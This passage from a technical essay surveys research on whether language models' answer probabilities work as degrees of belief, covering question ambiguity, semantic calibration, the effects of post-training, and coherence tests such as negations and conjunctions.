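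Ambiguity can also hide a model's doubt about one reading of a question. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the same building may be the tallest in the world whether height is measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. Suppose the two readings are equally likely, and a model gives "Burj Khalifa" a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.81 on the other. The string's overall probability is then 0.90, which is the average of the two credences and equals neither.

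Post-training can change the totals without changing the model's credences. A model that always answers on the more likely reading would give "1930" a probability of at least 0.95, even if its credence that the user meant the women's tournament were 40%. Post-training might instead lead the model to reply that the men's tournament was in 1930 and the women's in 1991, which expresses two propositions and doesn't fit any row of the table.

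### Ambiguity in real questions

Most research on this problem uses data from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. For each answer, the workers rewrote the question so that only that answer fitted. For example, one person had asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November.

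In the two parts of the data that the researchers checked most carefully, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer. In a sample of 100 items, 39% left open which event the question was about, 23% which person or thing, and 13% which time. When a question asked about "the new season" of a television series, the workers wrote separate versions for up to three recent seasons. *ASQA* (2022), which builds on the same data, reports that annotators found between 2 and 46 readings for each ambiguous question.

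The data are a limited guide to the decomposition in two ways. Annotators treated all the answers as equally plausible, so the data contain no numbers like the 0.6 and 0.4 in the World Cup example. Annotators also missed some readings. When Min and colleagues compared the answers that two workers had found independently, the overlap score was only 60.8 out of 100, so a further worker checked and combined the lists for those two parts of the data.

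### Sampling readings and answers together

Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model, with prompts whose examples showed it how to write an interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering. They sampled ten outputs and measured confidence as the share whose answer matched the model's answer at temperature 0. On clear questions, this share predicted correct answers about as well as the probability of the output string did, with an AUROC of 0.830 against 0.843 for the string probability. On AmbigQA, the share did much better than the string probability, with an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.731 and a calibration error of 0.120 against 0.316. Part of this gap may arise because the string included a written interpretation, so its probability also depended on how the model worded that interpretation.

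The share of matching answers estimates the left side of the formula, but it cannot show how much of the remaining doubt is about what the question means. In the main results, an answer counted as right if it was right on any reading of the question. By that standard "1930" is always correct, yet its share of the samples in the World Cup example would be around 0.57. When the researchers tried to predict from their scores whether a question was ambiguous, the best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

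### Clarifying the question first

To separate the two kinds of doubt, Hou and colleagues have a model write several clarifications of a question and answer each clarified version ten times. They then split the entropy of the averaged answers into two parts:

total entropy = mutual information between clarification and answer + average entropy after clarification

The mutual information is high when different clarifications lead to different answers. In the World Cup example, the total entropy is 0.84 nats if all other answers count as one class. Each reading alone leaves 0.20 nats, so the mutual information, which is the part due to ambiguity, is 0.64 nats.

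GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 200 questions from AmbigQA, and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. The mutual information separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when the dataset's own clarifications replaced GPT-4's. This is a best case, because the annotators who wrote those clarifications also decided which questions were ambiguous, but it suggests that the main difficulty is finding the possible readings of a question.

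Nahum and colleagues object to inferring ambiguity from answers at all. If two readings share an answer, or the model makes the same guess for both, the mutual information is 0 and the ambiguity goes undetected. If two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording elicits different answers, a clear question looks ambiguous. In one test, they kept the questions and clarifications fixed and replaced the answering model with a smaller one from the same family. The AUROC for detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA fell by up to 0.042.

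Their own method groups clarifications that mean the same, asks a model how likely each reading is, and computes the entropy of those weights, all without answering the question. The entropy would be 0.67 for the World Cup example. For the question of whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, the weights should favour the American bill over the Canadian and Australian ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA, the method scored 0.715, about the same as mutual information (0.720). Averaged over three benchmarks and the models tested on each, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method, and needed far less computation.

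Since AUROC reflects only the ranking, a method could score perfectly and still put the men's reading at 0.9 when it should be 0.6.

### Readings that a model does not know

A model can also seem certain because it has learned only one reading of a question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned only about the later film may give "Scarlett Johansson" a probability near 1. That probability can accurately measure the model's confidence about the 2016 film, but it doesn't indicate whether the model could answer for the 1967 film.

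The researchers' method, CircleClar, looks for the readings that a particular model can answer:

1. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers to the question.
2. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that this answer is the right one.
3. The model answers the rewritten question several times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it comes back often enough and more often than any other.

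The researchers tested the method on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, comparing the answers it kept with the correct answers each model could give to the dataset's clarified questions. The average overlap score was 46.3 out of 100 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 49.3 for GPT-5.5. Asking each model once for a list of answers gave scores of 24.5 and 46.9, respectively, so the extra check helped the stronger model much less.

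The share of step 3 replies that match the original answer estimates P(answer | question, reading), the part of the formula closest to a credence. Tang and colleagues only check whether this share passes a threshold. It might be too high as a measure of confidence, because the model already has the answer when it writes each clarification, and the clarification could hint at it. A false answer also passes the check if the model gives it consistently.

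They also treat two clarifications as equivalent if both have the same answer, so both ways of measuring the tallest building would count as one reading. That is reasonable for deciding whether to ask the user what they meant. Nahum and colleagues' grouping by meaning is better for credences, because a model may be more confident of the answer on one reading than on the other.

### Three sources of uncertainty

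Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, argue that splitting the entropy into two parts is not enough. Doubt that remains after clarification need not be ignorance: if the clarified question is how a fair coin will land, even a model that knows everything relevant should spread its probability evenly. They use several models and divide the total entropy into three terms:

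- Specification uncertainty is how far the answers on each reading differ from the same model's average over all readings. A clarification could remove it.
- Residual uncertainty is the average entropy once both the reading and the model are fixed.
- Epistemic uncertainty is how far each model's answers differ from the average over the models.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each of 1,971 AmbigQA questions, and an ensemble of fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma E2B answered them. The table shows each term's AUROC for recognizing ambiguous questions and for recognizing wrong answers to the 830 clear ones.

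| Term | Ambiguous questions | Wrong answers to clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.658 | 0.528 |
| Residual | 0.510 | 0.810 |
| Epistemic | 0.544 | 0.683 |
| Total entropy | 0.517 | 0.806 |

The total was almost useless for recognizing ambiguity, while the specification term worked moderately well. The specification and residual terms separated ambiguity from errors less clearly with an ensemble of four unrelated models. The specification term scored 0.602 for ambiguity and 0.723 for errors with that ensemble, slightly above the residual term's 0.720 for errors.

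On clear factual questions, the residual term probably reflects mostly each model's own doubt about the answer, since these questions have nothing random about them. That would explain the term's success at finding errors. The epistemic term captures only disagreement between models. Someone interested in one model's credence should therefore look at its answers to the clarified question, whatever the decomposition calls the remaining entropy.

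### Several correct answers to one question

A question can have several correct answers without being ambiguous. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both correct under the same reading of the question, so a model can be nearly certain that each is a correct answer while its probability is split between the two names.

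*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) mostly concerns this second situation, although it calls it ambiguity. The paper estimates a "true" distribution over the correct answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, which gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 for the name of a princess in *Frozen*. It defines a model's epistemic uncertainty as the divergence of the model's answers from this distribution, and tests whether semantic entropy ranks questions in the same order. Across six models, the chance of ranking a pair correctly was 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer. It dropped to 0.57–0.67 on the paper's version of AmbigQA and 0.52–0.59 on another set of questions with several answers, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

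They also prove that no formula based only on the model's output distribution can recover this divergence. For any given output distribution over K possible answers, the divergence depends on the true distribution. It is 0 if the true distribution equals the model's, but at least ln K if the true distribution puts all its probability on the model's least likely answer, to which the model assigns a probability of at most 1/K.

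The proof is sound, but the divergence is a doubtful measure of what a model knows, because how often Wikipedia mentions an answer is not a degree of belief that anyone should match. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% would have a divergence of 0.89 nats, more than the 0.69 of a model that is right half the time on a question with one answer, even though it might know that both are princesses.

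### When nothing fixes the reading

The World Cup totals could come from two readings of the question or from doubt about the answer under a single reading. Vashurin and colleagues point out that questions and answers alone do not determine how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. Even when the two readings are given, a probability of 0.57 for "1930" could be 0.6 × 0.95 or 0.95 × 0.6, where the first factor is the probability that the user means the men's tournament and the second is the probability of "1930" given that reading.

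The weights are hard to determine because they could measure what this user probably meant, how often people who type the question mean the men's tournament, or how often a model writes "men's" when asked for a clarification. If the user has one tournament in mind, that reading is correct, and the model can have a credence about which one it is. But a researcher may copy the bare question from a dataset without meaning either tournament. If nothing else in the context selects one, "1930" expresses no definite proposition, so 0.57 cannot be a credence in one.

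When the model answers "Burj Khalifa" without naming a criterion, it is also unclear from the output which reading it used, or whether it distinguished the two at all. Clarifications it writes in response to a separate prompt show which readings it can produce, but not which one it used to answer.

Researchers do not need the weights if they ask explicitly about the men's football tournament and measure the probability of "1930" there, which is 0.95 in the example. How much to specify depends on the question. "When did the film reach cinemas?" still does not specify the country, and the first Harry Potter film opened later in some countries than in Britain. The wording is specific enough to measure a credence if adding the country would change neither the answer nor the model's confidence in it.

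## Whether the summed probability behaves like a degree of belief

Even for a question with only one reading, a class probability may not be a credence. In the example about the capital of Australia, the class probabilities were 0.70 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney. If 0.70 is the model's credence that Canberra is the capital, it should do what credences do:

- Credences in rival answers that cover every possibility should add up to 1.
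- If the credences are well formed, answers with a credence of 0.70 should be right about 70% of the time.
- New evidence should raise or lower them by a suitable amount.
- Rewording a question without changing the information in it should leave them where they were.

Class probabilities for a single question always add up to 1, and so meet the first requirement, because each string belongs to exactly one class and the probabilities of all strings add up to 1. Even a model that produced random words would meet this requirement, so meeting it provides no information about the model. A test has to compare answers to different questions. For example, the probability of "the 1930s" when the question asks for the decade in which a bridge opened should equal the total probability of the years 1930 to 1939 when the question asks for the year. The way these two figures are calculated does not guarantee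 that they will agree.

### What it means for class probabilities to be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the second requirement and suggested why a model that learned only to predict tokens might meet it. Their collapsing function takes a question and a written answer and returns a class. The classes are usually meanings, but the theory allows any grouping, such as by first letter. The semantic confidence is the probability of the most probable class. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the top class is right for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 0.70, and the same holds at every other level.

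This definition covers only the top class. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the test checks only the 0.50. Calibration of the whole distribution would be better evidence that class probabilities work like credences. Nakkiran and colleagues consider full calibration too strong to expect in general, and it is impractical to estimate with many classes.

### A loss that no simple reweighting can lower

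A base model learns by reducing its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that when its semantic confidence is 0.70, the top class is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its loss by making every string in the top class less probable on these questions. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.643 and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 turns the 0.70 into 0.60. The average change in the loss is

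−0.6 × ln(0.60/0.70) − 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.30) = −0.023 nats.

The wording of the correct answer does not affect this result, because every string in the top class gets the same factor.

Nakkiran and colleagues consider all reweightings of this kind. Each one assigns every level of confidence a factor between about 0.37 and 2.72 and applies that factor to all the strings in the top class. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when none of these reweightings would lower its average loss on them. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when none of them would lower that loss by much.

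The theorem does not show that real models reach the optimum. To argue that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. One reason to believe this is that developers watch the loss on text outside the training data and stop training before it rises.

### Why the model has to predict its own answer

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" answers less probable, it must change its token probabilities from the first token on. The table applies the factor of 0.643 to the earlier example, treating each first word as one token. Of the answers that begin with "It's", 80% name Canberra, so the factor for this group is 0.8 × 0.643 + 0.2 = 0.714.

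| First word | Probability before | Chance that the answer names Canberra | Factor | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.34 |
| "It's" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.714 | 0.24 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.09 |
| "Sydney" | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

To make this adjustment, the model needs its overall confidence of 0.70 and, for each possible first word, the chance that an answer starting with that word will name Canberra. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could do the reweighting if it had these figures at every step. Their main conjecture is that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training text if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution over answers before it starts writing, even if it does not know which answer is correct.

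The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to a loss that no reweighting of the top class can lower | Proved |
| Base models reach a loss that no easily learned reweighting can lower | Assumed; a proof exists for a weaker claim |
| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured; the proof shows only that it is easy to represent |
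| Base models that can predict their own answers are calibrated | Conjectured; supported by experiments |

### Tests of the conjecture

The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets and sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Two datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition problems. They prompted the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

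Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Full sentences allow many more wordings of the same answer, so this is good evidence that the calibration holds for classes of equivalent answers and not just for particular strings. Models with less than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. A model with low accuracy can still be calibrated if its answers vary a lot on the questions it gets wrong.

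To test the conjecture more directly, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to produce the original model's final answers immediately, with the same frequencies. On GSM8K, the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The training used only the model's own answers, so researchers could in principle predict whether a model is calibrated without knowing any correct answers. The correlation does not prove the proposed mechanism, because the response styles also differ in other ways.

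The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On such questions, a model that reproduces what people write could consistently give a false answer.

### Why reasoning can make a model underconfident

Base models were calibrated when they answered maths problems immediately, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step. This fits the conjecture, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

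The base models were underconfident in this setting. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem end in 42 and the rest are spread over many wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.60, but the accuracy is close to 1 if the most common answer is right on nearly every such problem.

The 0.60 is a good forecast of whether one more attempt would succeed, but it is too low as a degree of belief in 42 for anyone who has seen all the attempts. A person who did a calculation ten times, getting 42 six times and a different wrong-looking result each of the other four times, should be more than 60% sure of 42, because independent mistakes rarely agree. The class probability is then evidence for the answer rather than a sensible credence in it.

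### What post-training does to class probabilities

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated in all three response styles, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find out which kind of training was responsible. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with direct preference optimization to favour the better of two answers, was much worse calibrated. This is consistent with the theory, because only the first two kinds of training minimize the loss in the theorem.

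Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training on maths problems raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on how consistently the model gives that answer. It adds a second reward that makes correct answers agree with each other and wrong answers scatter. This can make class probabilities a better guide to correctness, but it is less clear that it makes them a better guide to belief, since the training rewards the scatter itself.

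Commercial models can have very large calibration errors. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, sampled 50 answers per question from five of these models. The usual way of measuring semantic confidence is biased because the largest class's share of the samples is, on average, higher than that class's probability. For example, if two answers each have a probability of 0.50, whichever appears more often in ten samples will have an average share of 0.62. To correct this bias, the researchers used half the samples to choose an answer and the other half to measure its share.

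The table shows their results on SimpleQA, with calibration errors in percentage points. For comparison, the last column uses each model's confidence as stated in words.

| Model | Accuracy | Error of the class share | Error of the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 17.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 34.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 17.2 | 37.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 34.9 | 60.6 |
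| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 51.2 | 60.2 |

Correcting the bias reduced the errors by at most 2 points, so sampling explains little of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the errors were between 44 and 67 points. The difficulty of the questions alone probably doesn't explain these errors, because base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA in the earlier tests.

The class share had a smaller error than the stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. In one exception, Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, the model's most common answer had an average share of 83.5% but was right only 48.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues call the class probability "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". A large error could mean that the model is sincerely overconfident, as people sometimes are, or just that it always gives its best guess.

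### Whether the figures respond to wording and evidence

A confidence method can be well calibrated even if it ignores the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that bases confidence only on the difficulty of each question, so every answer to the same question gets the same confidence. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.83, even though it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

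They propose three further checks. Confidence should stay the same when someone rewords the instructions, stay the same across answers with the same meaning, and change when the answer's meaning changes. Across 11 models, most of the ten methods they tested passed the first two checks but did poorly on the third. They did not test methods that count sampled answers, because the checks require several samples.

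Class probabilities pass the second check by construction, because all the wordings in a class share one probability. They can fail the third if two different answers are equally common, but this is not a defect in a credence, since someone who cannot decide between Canberra and Sydney should give them equal credence. Only the first check is informative for class probabilities, and it requires an experiment.

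Dixon ran such an experiment with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. It used simulated cases with three possible states, where the correct probability of each state given the evidence was known exactly. Dixon compared these probabilities with the ones the models gave to the three permitted answers. At first the two matched poorly. The entropy of the models' probabilities had almost no correlation (−0.001) with the entropy of the correct ones. In one case from a similar study, described in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), both models put nearly all their probability on one state when most of it belonged on another.

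Dixon then used 240 cases to fit a correction and tested it on 100 others. The correlation between the entropies rose to 0.742, and the corrected probabilities were close to the true ones on average. The correction can work because extreme probabilities can still differ in useful ways. For example, 0.999 and 0.99999 both look like certainty, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100, and Dixon's correction uses the logarithms of such odds.

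The estimates mostly met the requirements on wording and evidence, though the experiments were small:

- Paraphrasing the prompt kept the estimates within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1 mini and 100% for GPT-4o mini.
- Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these rates to 70.8% and 81.3%, although the prompt contained the same information.
- Removing evidence made the estimates clearly less accurate.
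- Contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of the repeated trials.

In a separate test on 200 pieces of market commentary, Dixon compared the probabilities of answer phrases with the probabilities the same model printed when asked for them. The phrase probabilities picked the reference answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the printed ones. They also did better on two scores that penalize misplaced confidence.

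These results show that the output probabilities contain information about how strongly the evidence supports each state. But fitting the correction required knowing the correct probabilities, so the corrected figure is an outside estimate based on the model's output. The uncorrected figure is the model's own, and in this experiment it was a poor measure of how uncertain the model should have been.

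### The choice of temperature and sampling method

Keeling and Street object to treating answer frequencies as credences. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, but the frequencies also depend on the temperature and the sampling method, which the user chooses. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, setting p to 0.6 excludes "Sydney" and raises the share of "Canberra" from 70% to 100% without changing the model's weights.

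One reply is that a temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because training typically uses that value. Setting p to 1 as well keeps every token in the draw, so the frequencies reflect the distribution that the model learned. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their experiments, but many other studies do not. Some choose the temperature for its effect on the results. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, adjusts it to improve the calibration of semantic confidence. That is a sensible way to build a useful score, but the score then depends partly on the researchers' calibration data, as Dixon's does.

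The reply works best for base models, because their training loss depends on the probabilities at temperature 1 and post-training has not yet pushed those probabilities towards a single best response.

Keeling and Street accept that the right settings remove the distortion, but point out that this does not give a positive reason to treat the frequencies as credences. People do not usually vary their answers in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia says "Canberra" every time, rather than "Sydney" three times out of ten, and if asked, adds that they are not certain. Anyone who infers credences from frequencies therefore has to explain why a model's uncertainty should appear as variation in its answers.

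### Forecasting an answer and believing it

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory partly explains why base models' class probabilities matched their accuracy in the tests. The answers printed after quiz questions are mostly correct, so a model that lowers its loss on such text should end up with this match.

But the theory requires only that the model can predict what it will write. Suppose a prompt begins a story about a character who wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a quiz in the story asks the character to name the capital. A good model will give "Sydney" a class probability near 1. That probability may be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of what such characters say, and it would stay high under any paraphrase of the prompt, but it would not be a credence that Sydney is the capital. The two are harder to tell apart with an ordinary quiz question, because the answer people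 are likely to write is usually also true.

Keeling and Street understand credences as internal states that, together with an agent's goals, explain what it does. On this view, a credence of 0.70 that Canberra is Australia's capital should also affect how the model plans a trip to the Australian parliament, which bets it accepts and whether it agrees that Sydney is the capital. If the 0.70 predicts only how often the model answers "Canberra" to one question, it is a forecast of those answers rather than a credence.

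## Asking the model whether a statement is true

The class probability of "Canberra" predicts how often a model will give that answer. Researchers can instead put the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia in the prompt, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the reply "True", usually called P(True). P(True) looks more like a credence than a class probability does, because the statement is fixed in advance and the model only has to label it true or false.

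### The original procedure

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, set out the method in tests of Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters:

1. The model answers a question at a temperature of 1.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The program reads the probability that the model continues with "(A)".

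In one version, the second prompt also lists five answers that the model sampled for the same question. If the question is who was the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then judges whether one of these answers, such as James Monroe, is correct.

The researchers had first tried using multiple-choice questions for this, with the last option replaced by "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and accuracy and calibration got worse. Asking the model to judge one answer at a time worked better. On a mixture of correct and incorrect options from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near probabilities of 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

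The models were worse at judging their own answers, probably because the wrong answers a model produces are ones it rates as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but usually stayed close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model the five samples helped a lot with short answers and less with computer programs and long solutions to maths problems.

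Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model post-trained on human feedback. Its calibration was poor on three multiple-choice tests, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86.

### What the format removes and what it leaves

When a model answers an open question, the probability of a single answer is split between "USA" and "United States". With P(True), each answer has a separate prompt, where the probability is divided only between "True" and "False", so both answers can get 0.95. This also works for answers that differ in precision, because "Anna lives in France" can get a higher probability than "Anna lives in Paris".

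The reply can still take several forms, such as "True", "true" and "TRUE", with or without a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities of these variants. Li and colleagues did the same for "yes" and "no" with Qwen3.8-27B. The combined probability of the answer words had a median of 0.968, so other replies usually had little probability.

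The phrasing of the statement can matter more. The method does not guarantee that a model will give the same P(True) to "Talc is softer than diamonds" and "Diamond is harder than talc", which express the same proposition.

Models may also lean towards one of the two replies whatever the statement. Suppose a model's credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.70, but a tendency to agree adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "True", where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Then P(True) is 0.79 for "Canberra is the capital" and 0.41 for "Canberra is not the capital". These add up to about 1.2 instead of 1, which reveals the lean. If the lean is the same for both statements, it can be removed by subtracting the second statement's log-odds from the first's, halving the result and converting it back to a probability, which gives 0.70 again.

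### A statement and its negation

Li and colleagues ran this check on 480 pairs of questions about the labels in their 160 items. In each pair, one question asked whether a label applied and the other asked whether it did not. They measured Qwen's confidence both from the probability of its first token and from the probabilities it wrote out.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
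|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, written out | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen often rejected both a statement and its negation because its first-token probabilities were so low. On average, it gave a probability of 0.11 to the claim that a premise entailed a hypothesis and 0.42 to the claim that it did not. Random variation between repeated requests explains very little of this. For Jev, such variation would produce an average distance of only 0.013.

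A model that always answers near 0 or 1 could look coherent just because its answers leave less room for the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to something other than 1. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs for which Jev and Qwen gave the positive statement similar probabilities. The sum's distance from 1 was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first token. Jev's violations occurred mostly when it was unsure, while Qwen's were about as large when it was confident as when it was unsure.

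The written probabilities were coarse, with about 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05. These add up to exactly 1 when the model gives one value to a statement and the other to its negation. On average, Qwen's sums were too high when it wrote the probabilities out and too low when the researchers read them from the first token, so the two methods cannot both measure the same credence correctly. The experiment used only one wording of each question, so some of the incoherence may come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than a difficulty with negation.

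Stronger models pass this test more easily, as GPT-5 did in experiments by Imannezhad and colleagues. But a model that gave 0.5 to every statement would also pass, so tests with more structure are more informative.

### Conjunctions and other combinations

"Anna lives in Paris and works in a bank" entails "Anna lives in Paris", so the first statement cannot deserve a higher credence than the second. People often break this rule, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that earlier language models violated both this rule and the rule for negations.

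Li and colleagues tested a related case, in which one statement entails another. If a label is "neutral", it cannot be "contradiction", so the statement that it is not "contradiction" should get at least as much probability as the statement that it is "neutral". In checks of this kind, the entailed statement's probability was lower by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of cases for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen's first token.

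Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over all possibilities z.

One item concerned whether a textile plant would close. The prompt gave the track records of three news sources and their current reports. In separate prompts, Potash asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one of the sources was careful, the probability of closure if that source was careful, and the probability of closure if it was careless. The correct values were, in that order, 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. The first follows from the other three, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The models wrote out their probabilities, so their answers were stated probabilities rather than P(True).

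Other items joined several invented facts into one claim. If z is one of those facts, the claim is false whenever z is false, and the formula becomes

P(whole claim) = P(part) × P(whole claim | part).

In one example, part of a claim has a probability of 0.487, and the whole claim has a probability of 0.939 given that part. The probability of the whole claim must therefore be the product of the two, about 0.46. A model that follows this rule cannot give the whole claim a higher probability than the part.

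The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its other probabilities. A distance of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and a distance of 0.80 is the gap between 50% and 69%.

| Model | All items | Joined claims, evidence described in words | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
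| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1,100 |

The two best models were within about 2 percentage points of coherence on average. On the simpler synthetic items that stated every number, all seven models came close. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

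Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the calculated ones, as the conjunction fallacy would lead us to expect for claims joined by "and". Gemini's direct answers were lower than the calculated ones, especially for those claims, so not all models show the fallacy.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from inconsistent judgments. GLM's violations mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini had the same average distance as GLM, but much more of it persisted across wordings. Only violations that persist could be incoherence in a model's credences, if the model has credences at all. In every model, larger violations also went with less accurate answers, so the test is useful even when nobody knows the truth.

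Bets offer another way to measure incoherence. Paleka and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts by the opportunities to profit from their inconsistent odds. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events constructed from stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Incoherence increased when the events had richer logical relations, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

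Requiring exact coherence would be too strict. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of its measured pairs satisfied all four constraints exactly, although modest adjustments were usually enough to make the pairs coherent.

### Generating an answer and judging it

If the class probability and P(True) both measured credence, they should be about equal for an unambiguous question with one correct answer. A model that answers "Canberra" 70% of the time should then give the statement a P(True) near 0.70.

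Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, found that models often reject their own answers. ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4's answers and judgments agreed in only 76% of cases. Such disagreements can be coherent. If a model has a credence of 0.30 that the answer is Sydney and samples that answer, it should then judge it to be false. That explanation doesn't apply to simple arithmetic, where the model should be nearly certain of the answer.

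Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence for Llama 3.1 70B in their study of questions with several correct answers. The table shows averages.

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
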